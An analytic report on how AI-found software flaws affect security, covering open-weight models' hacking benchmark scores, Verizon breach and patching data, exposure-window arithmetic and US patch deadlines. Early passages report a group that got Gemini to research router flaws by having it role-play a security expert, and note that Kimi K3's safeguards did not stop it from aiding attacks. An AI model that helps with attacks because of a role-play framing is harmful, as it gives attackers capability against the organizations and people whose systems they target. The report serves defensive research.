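Restricting a model to defenders helps only until attackers have something as good, and attackers have had some AI throughout. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit held by an attacker that it believed AI had helped develop, and said that finding it may have stopped a large attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyse flaws and test exploits, and an alleged China-linked group that tricked Google's Gemini into researching router flaws by having it play a security expert.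 By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

The AI company that runs a closed model can refuse requests for help with attacks or ban the user. A developer has no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that on 70 narrow tests GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and that the gap was somewhat longer for attacks with many steps. CAISI, the US government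 body that tests AI models, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up between August and November 2026. But Epoch AI put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits. If open-weight models follow the trend, the delay would be closer to 11 to 14 months, and they would catch up between March and June 2027.

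Scores on ExploitBench favour the later dates. The test measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

| Model | Who can use it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by downloading it | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, by downloading it | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 41% |
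| Claude Mythos Preview | Organizations Anthropic chose | 57% |

The scores come from two rounds of testing, and GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier one, so differences of a few points mean little. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, never reached the final stage, running its own commands. The best models in the same comparison reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, TechInformed reports. The leading US models averaged 76% in that round, according to the news site The Decoder. Defenders with the newest models therefore kept a clear lead in building exploits even as the open models improved.

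The lead was smaller in long attacks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company network, although the network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model solved tasks in a set on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models had first solved any of those tasks only a few months before Kimi K3 did. Irregular also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

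The head start helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs before it ends. In the queue model, the invented company needed 28 months to clear its backlog with its existing staff and about five months with twice the repair capacity. A lead of four to seven months could be long enough with the doubled capacity but would be far too short with the existing staff. AISI warns that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

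Restricting access protects even less against attackers who work from published patches. They need a model that can understand a fix, and many already can. Each flaw a Glasswing firm repairs gives them another patch to study. Between June and September, the 13 firms published about 1,900 flaws a month, more than five times the rate before the launch. Mosk's comparison of the number of exploited flaws ends before June.

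### What data from 2027 could settle

The most useful measure will be the number of zero-days in the Glasswing firms' products compared with the number at similar firms. Mosk's method can handle longer follow-up periods without a change in design. If the Glasswing firms' products normally have four zero-days a month, it would take roughly six months of data to detect a fall of a half, and more than two years to detect a fall of a quarter. The six months should probably start in 2027, because most of the zero-days of 2026 were already in preparation before the launch.

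| Zero-days at firms with early access | Zero-days at similar firms without it | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Stay the same | Defenders found flaws before attackers did |
| Fall | Rise | Attackers moved to other targets, or improved everywhere and were held off only by firms with the model |
| Stay the same | Rise | Attackers improved, and the model offset it |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | The model mostly found flaws that attackers were not going to use |

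Researchers will struggle to find a comparison group because so many organizations now have strong models. Anthropic could help by publishing which organizations it added in June and when each got access. Researchers could then compare organizations that had access with those that did not have it yet. The partners could also publish how many confirmed flaws are waiting for repair, which would show whether that number is growing despite the quick repairs in Mosk's data.

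An easier test would not require waiting for new attacks. Researchers with access to the model could give it the old code of products that attackers later broke into, and count how many of the exploited flaws it finds. They would have to choose flaws that became public after the model was trained, so that it could not recall them from its training data. If the model finds most of them, defenders could plausibly use it to find such flaws before attackers do. If it finds few, thousands more discoveries of the same kind would do little to reduce zero-day attacks.

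By mid-2027, VulnCheck will also be able to have tracked the flaws published in early 2026 for at least a year, long enough to compare AI-found flaws with others of the same age. Google Threat Intelligence Group reviewed the zero-days of 2025, and a similar review of 2026 would show whether August's count of 22 was a one-month spike or the start of a rise. None of these sources counts the organizations that attackers broke into, a number that depends on how many had installed the fixes.

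## Breach records and surveys on how fast fixes are installed

Verizon, the US telecommunications company, publishes the best-known yearly count of break-ins and also collects data on how quickly organizations patch.

### Verizon's 2026 figures

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its annual data breach report, covers more than 22,000 breaches that exposed data to unauthorized people. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, making flaws the most common way in. Stolen passwords, previously the most common, fell from 22% to 13%, though three points of that drop came from a new category that Verizon added. These percentages exclude breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misconduct. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that flaws were behind 20% of breaches in healthcare and 38% in manufacturing.

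Almost a hundred organizations supply the cases, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. Verizon calls this a "sample of convenience" and does not claim that it represents all breaches. This year Verizon also collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. One campaign can use a single flaw against hundreds of companies, so the change in collection may account for part of the rise from 20% to 31%. Verizon's margin of error, under one percentage point, accounts only for random variation.

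The breaches happened between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, and the patching data run to the end of 2025. Both datasets end months before Project Glasswing began in April 2026, so they show how well organizations installed fixes before the surge in AI-found flaws, but not whether the surge helped or hurt security.

Attackers already had some help from AI. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people it had acted against for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the break-in techniques these people asked about, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years, so AI help for attackers does not necessarily lead to more successful attacks.

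### The same four flaws, more or less

Verizon based its patching figures on scans at more than 13,000 organizations for the exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue. These are the flaws that organizations have most reason to fix.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue flaws to fix at the median organization | 11 | 16 |
| Flaws fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws fixed on some machines | 50% | 58% |
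| Flaws fixed on none | 12% | 16% |
| Median days until every machine had the fix | 32 | 43 |

The 43-day figure can cover only the flaws that an organization finished fixing, about a quarter of the total. For most of the others, some machines were still open to attack when Verizon counted.

The typical organization had about 45% more flaws but finished fixing roughly the same number, since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four. This calculation is rough because organizations with many flaws count for more in the percentages than in the median, but the result matches what the weak-link formula predicts when the last step has a fixed capacity. *Security Stagflation*, from CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards, similarly describes the Verizon data as showing a growing pile of findings and stagnant productivity in fixing them.

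Fixing looks less stagnant in data from Qualys, a company that sells scanning software and supplied some of Verizon's records. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, and its total for catalogue flaws rose 78%, from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025. Four weeks after the count began, 27% were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Organizations therefore closed about 216 million within four weeks in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of 59%.

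*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, gives a median of nine days to close a flaw on a single machine, compared with Verizon's 43 days for closing it everywhere. The two figures probably fit together because most machines are easy to update and a few are not. An IT department can send an update to 5,000 laptops with almost as little work as to 500, and one update may close ten flaws at once. But a server that nobody dares to restart takes as long as ever, and the organization has not finished until that server is fixed too.

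Abbasi concludes that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap, and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. The company's own data are more encouraging. The share of flaws still open after four weeks fell from about 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024, while the load more than quadrupled. The share still open after one week hardly changed, staying between 60% and 70% every year. Verizon suggests that this may reflect a limit on how fast patching can go when it depends on human approval.

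### Eighteen years of web servers

The delay is much older than AI. In *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024) followed more than 150,000 medium and large American organizations from 2000 to 2018, all of which used Apache, a free program that runs websites. They read its version number from old copies of the sites in the Internet Archive and checked which known flaws that version had.

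In an average month, 68% of the organizations studied ran a software version with a known severe flaw, according to NBER's study summary, *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024). This included 57% that already had a fixed version available. Releasing fixes sooner could therefore have helped only the other 11%.

These monthly shares imply a minimum delay. An organization that was behind in 57% of the months over 18 years was exposed for about 123 months. Apache had 28 severe flaws in that time, so the average exposure per severe flaw was more than four months. Estimates based on version numbers may be too high, since some Linux distributors add security fixes to an old version without changing its number.

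The effort of updating explains some of the delay. Organizations whose websites ran on a large cloud service were 11% to 20% less likely to have a severe flaw that they could have fixed, probably because the host helps with updates. They also installed small updates sooner than major new versions. Fear of attack seems to have mattered less, since a recent data breach in the same industry or state made no consistent difference. Most of the variation between organizations remained unexplained.

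Organizations in the study updated faster when a release fixed more severe flaws, but more slowly when it also fixed minor ones or added features. AI tools find many minor flaws, and software makers ship the fixes together, as Mozilla did, so AI searches could slow installation. A maker could release the severe fixes separately, as the study suggests, but customers would then have more updates to install.

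### How soon attackers strike

Estimates of the time from disclosure to attack differ greatly. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), compiled at Luxembourg's computer incident centre, gathers public evidence on 3,758 exploited flaws and cites earlier studies. Mayoral-Vilches uses the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset on the speed of attacks.

| Source | Flaws counted | Time from disclosure to attack |
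|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches | Exploited flaws, 2025 to mid-2026 | Median 0 days |
| Study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite | 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 and exploited | Average 5 days |
| VulnCheck | Exploited flaws it listed in early 2026 | Median 80 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 2,389 flaws with evidence of attack after disclosure | Median 298 days |

The longest estimate is too long because about two-thirds of the attack dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected are the days when a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. Their median leaves out the days when a catalogue added flaws in bulk, but ordinary listings are late too. They also found that one of their data feeds had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, an error that produced 40% of the dates in their first attempt.

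The shortest estimate is probably too short, at least as a sign of change. The Zero Day Clock's median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025, but recent flaws have had little time to attract late attacks. Suppose attackers eventually use nine flaws from each year, four on the day of disclosure and five at least two years later. After one year, the median is zero because only the four quick attacks have happened. After ten years, it is two years or more. The median can therefore fall sharply for recent years even if attackers have not sped up. Attackers may well have sped up, since VulnCheck's median also fell, but the size of the drop is unreliable.

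All four figures also leave out the vast majority of flaws, which nobody ever attacks, so a median of zero does not mean an organization must install every fix on the first day. But attackers can be very quick when they do choose a new flaw. Security Boulevard (2026) gives the example of Marimo, a little-known programming tool, where the gap was 9 hours and 41 minutes, less time than most approval processes take.

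Old flaws matter at least as much as new ones. Verizon looked at 991 catalogue flaws with recent attack activity and found that nearly half were attacked almost every day. Only a fifth of that group had received their CVE in 2024 or 2025. For the rest, organizations had had about two years to install the fix. Installing a fix in the third month is too late to stop the fastest attackers, but it still protects against many later attacks.

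### The payroll server's exposure window

The hospital in the payroll example is exposed from the day attackers can use the flaw until the day it installs the fix. Suppose a researcher reports the flaw and the repair takes 110 days, roughly the typical time in Mosk's data for flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to Glasswing firms before those firms had the model. Attackers study the fix and start using the flaw five days after the fix is released. The hospital installs the fix after 43 days, Verizon's median.

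| | Fix released | Attacks begin | Hospital installs | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Day 110 | Day 115 | Day 153 | 38 |
| Repair five times faster | Day 22 | Day 27 | Day 65 | 38 |
| Repair five times faster, but installation takes 60 days | Day 22 | Day 27 | Day 82 | 55 |
| Repair unchanged, installation in 14 days | Day 110 | Day 115 | Day 124 | 9 |

Faster repair moves the whole sequence 88 days earlier but leaves the exposure at 38 days. The exposure grows if the maker also releases more updates and the hospital falls behind, and only faster installation shortens it.

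Faster repair does help against an attacker who finds the flaw independently. If the chance of that is 0.2% a day, cutting repair time from 110 days to 22 lowers the total chance from about 20% to 4%. The gain is larger if attackers are already using the flaw on day 0, because exposure then falls from 153 days to 65. In the 2023 study, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws were zero-days. But makers already hurry in such cases. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws whose first recorded fix came after the first recorded attack, with a median gap of 7.6 days.

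If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from five days to one, the hospital's exposure rises only from 38 days to 42, so most of it comes from the hospital's delay in installing the fix.

### Government deadlines

The US government has tried to speed up fixes by setting deadlines. According to Automox, a company that sells patching software, a 2019 directive gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to fix flaws in systems reachable from the internet. A 2021 directive gave them about two weeks to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue.

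A difference-in-differences comparison between federal agencies and similar organizations could measure the effect of the deadlines. But Verizon and Qualys combine the data from all their organizations, and their four-year comparison starts in 2022, after both directives. The improvement between 2022 and 2024 is consistent with the catalogue helping all organizations choose what to patch first, but they may have improved for other reasons, and the 2025 figures were worse even though the directives had not changed.

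CISA (2026) replaced both directives on 10 June. The new one, BOD 26-04, tells agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. According to Tenable, another security company, the deadline now depends on four criteria: whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it does. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether attackers have already got in, CyberScoop reports. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines.

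A three-day deadline is very short when organizations close only 30% to 40% of catalogue flaws on their machines in the first week. But a rule that defers most flaws suits an organization that fully fixes only about four a year, because the choice of those four matters a great deal. Verizon's data support choosing flaws by how recently they were attacked. The chance that attackers return to a flaw halves after about 30 days without an attack, and after a year without one it is no higher than for a flaw with no history of attack.

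CISA cited attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change. The effect of the change will be easier to measure than that of the older directives if the agency publishes installation times from before and after the deadline.

### Automatic updates and their limits

Automatic updates, like Firefox's, remove the wait for a person to act. Servers on cloud services are outdated less often, which suggests that it helps when organizations don't have to install updates themselves, although organizations that choose cloud services may differ in other ways.

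To remove a flaw from a computer, an updater has to cover every copy of the affected program. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of patching on Windows computers, describes how an old version of a program can arrive bundled with other software and have no updater of its own. If that old version becomes the default for opening a type of file, attackers can exploit it even though a newer copy on the same computer is up to date. The study cites an estimate that a typical user had to manage 14 separate update systems.

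Automatic installation also cannot start until the device's maker has prepared the update. *Aftershock* (2026) traced fixes from the Linux kernel to Google's Pixel phones, which run a version of it. The median fix took 181 days to arrive, or about 150 days counted from the public disclosure of the flaw. Linux distributions shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day, so the delay is not inherent in the software. Like the hospital waiting for the payroll company to rebuild its product, the phone's owner must wait for the maker's update, and meanwhile an attacker can read the published kernel fix.

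### Why organizations wait

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that a new version may be incompatible with another system, and that a careless rollout can stop the whole organization from working. It advises organizations to work out which checks they need and which are only bureaucratic habit. The distinction matters because AI could speed up some testing but will not shorten a two-week wait for a committee to meet.

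Some equipment seldom gets updates. RAND, a research organization, found that minor updates came out every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Older devices may get none. Between June and October 2025, internet scans for Verizon's report found 45,000 to 50,000 wireless modems that anyone could reach online and that their maker no longer supported. Mining companies and utilities often use such modems to connect remote sites. Verizon says the modems are hard to replace, even for owners who want to replace them, and suggests cutting them off from the rest of the network in the meantime.

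The high share of flaws fixed on only some machines may be partly due to unclear ownership. Verizon notes that there can be good reasons for leaving a machine unfixed. There can also be bad ones, such as a server having belonged to a department that no longer exists. Suppliers add to the difficulty because an organization cannot install fixes on their computers. In the report, 48% of breaches involved another company, up from 30% a year earlier.

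Owners also have less incentive to replace the old modems because attackers use them as relays to hide attacks on other organizations. The owner would pay for the replacement, but others would get much of the benefit.

Suppose installing an update on a hospital's payroll server this month costs $10,000 in staff time and disruption. Waiting a month adds a 0.5% chance of a break-in that would cost the hospital $1 million and its employees, whose bank details are on the server, another $2 million. The expected cost of waiting is $5,000 for the hospital and $15,000 for everyone together. A hospital that looks only at its own budget will wait, even though installing the update now would cost less overall.

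In this example, the hospital would install the update out of self-interest once the added risk passed 1% a month. More attacks would therefore push some organizations to patch sooner, but only after others had been breached. A binding deadline, or a law that made the hospital pay for its employees' losses, would have the same effect earlier. Murciano-Goroff and his colleagues add that much of the delay may be due to inattention, which higher stakes would not necessarily fix.

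### Asking security teams what they changed

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes the 13,000 organizations in the patching data as "polled", but the data come from scanners. Scanners have the advantage of finding servers that managers have forgotten, but they cannot record whether an organization hired people or dropped an approval step when it adopted AI. Researchers have to ask organizations about these complementary changes, which mattered in the studies of firms and hospitals.

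Survey answers about hiring and approval rules are probably reliable, because a security manager knows whether the team hired two people or lets low-risk updates go out without a meeting. Estimates of speed are much less reliable, as the university analysts' guesses about their own ticket times suggest. Teams proud of their new tools may also be more willing to answer a survey than teams that bought one and never used it.

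Even accurate survey answers would not show that a staffing change sped up patching, because a team may hire after a break-in, when it would have patched faster anyway. Researchers could get better evidence by surveying the same teams before and after they adopt AI and comparing the answers with their scanner records, which they would first have to keep. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recommends that organizations set a target for installing critical fixes on every affected machine and start by measuring how long this takes them now.
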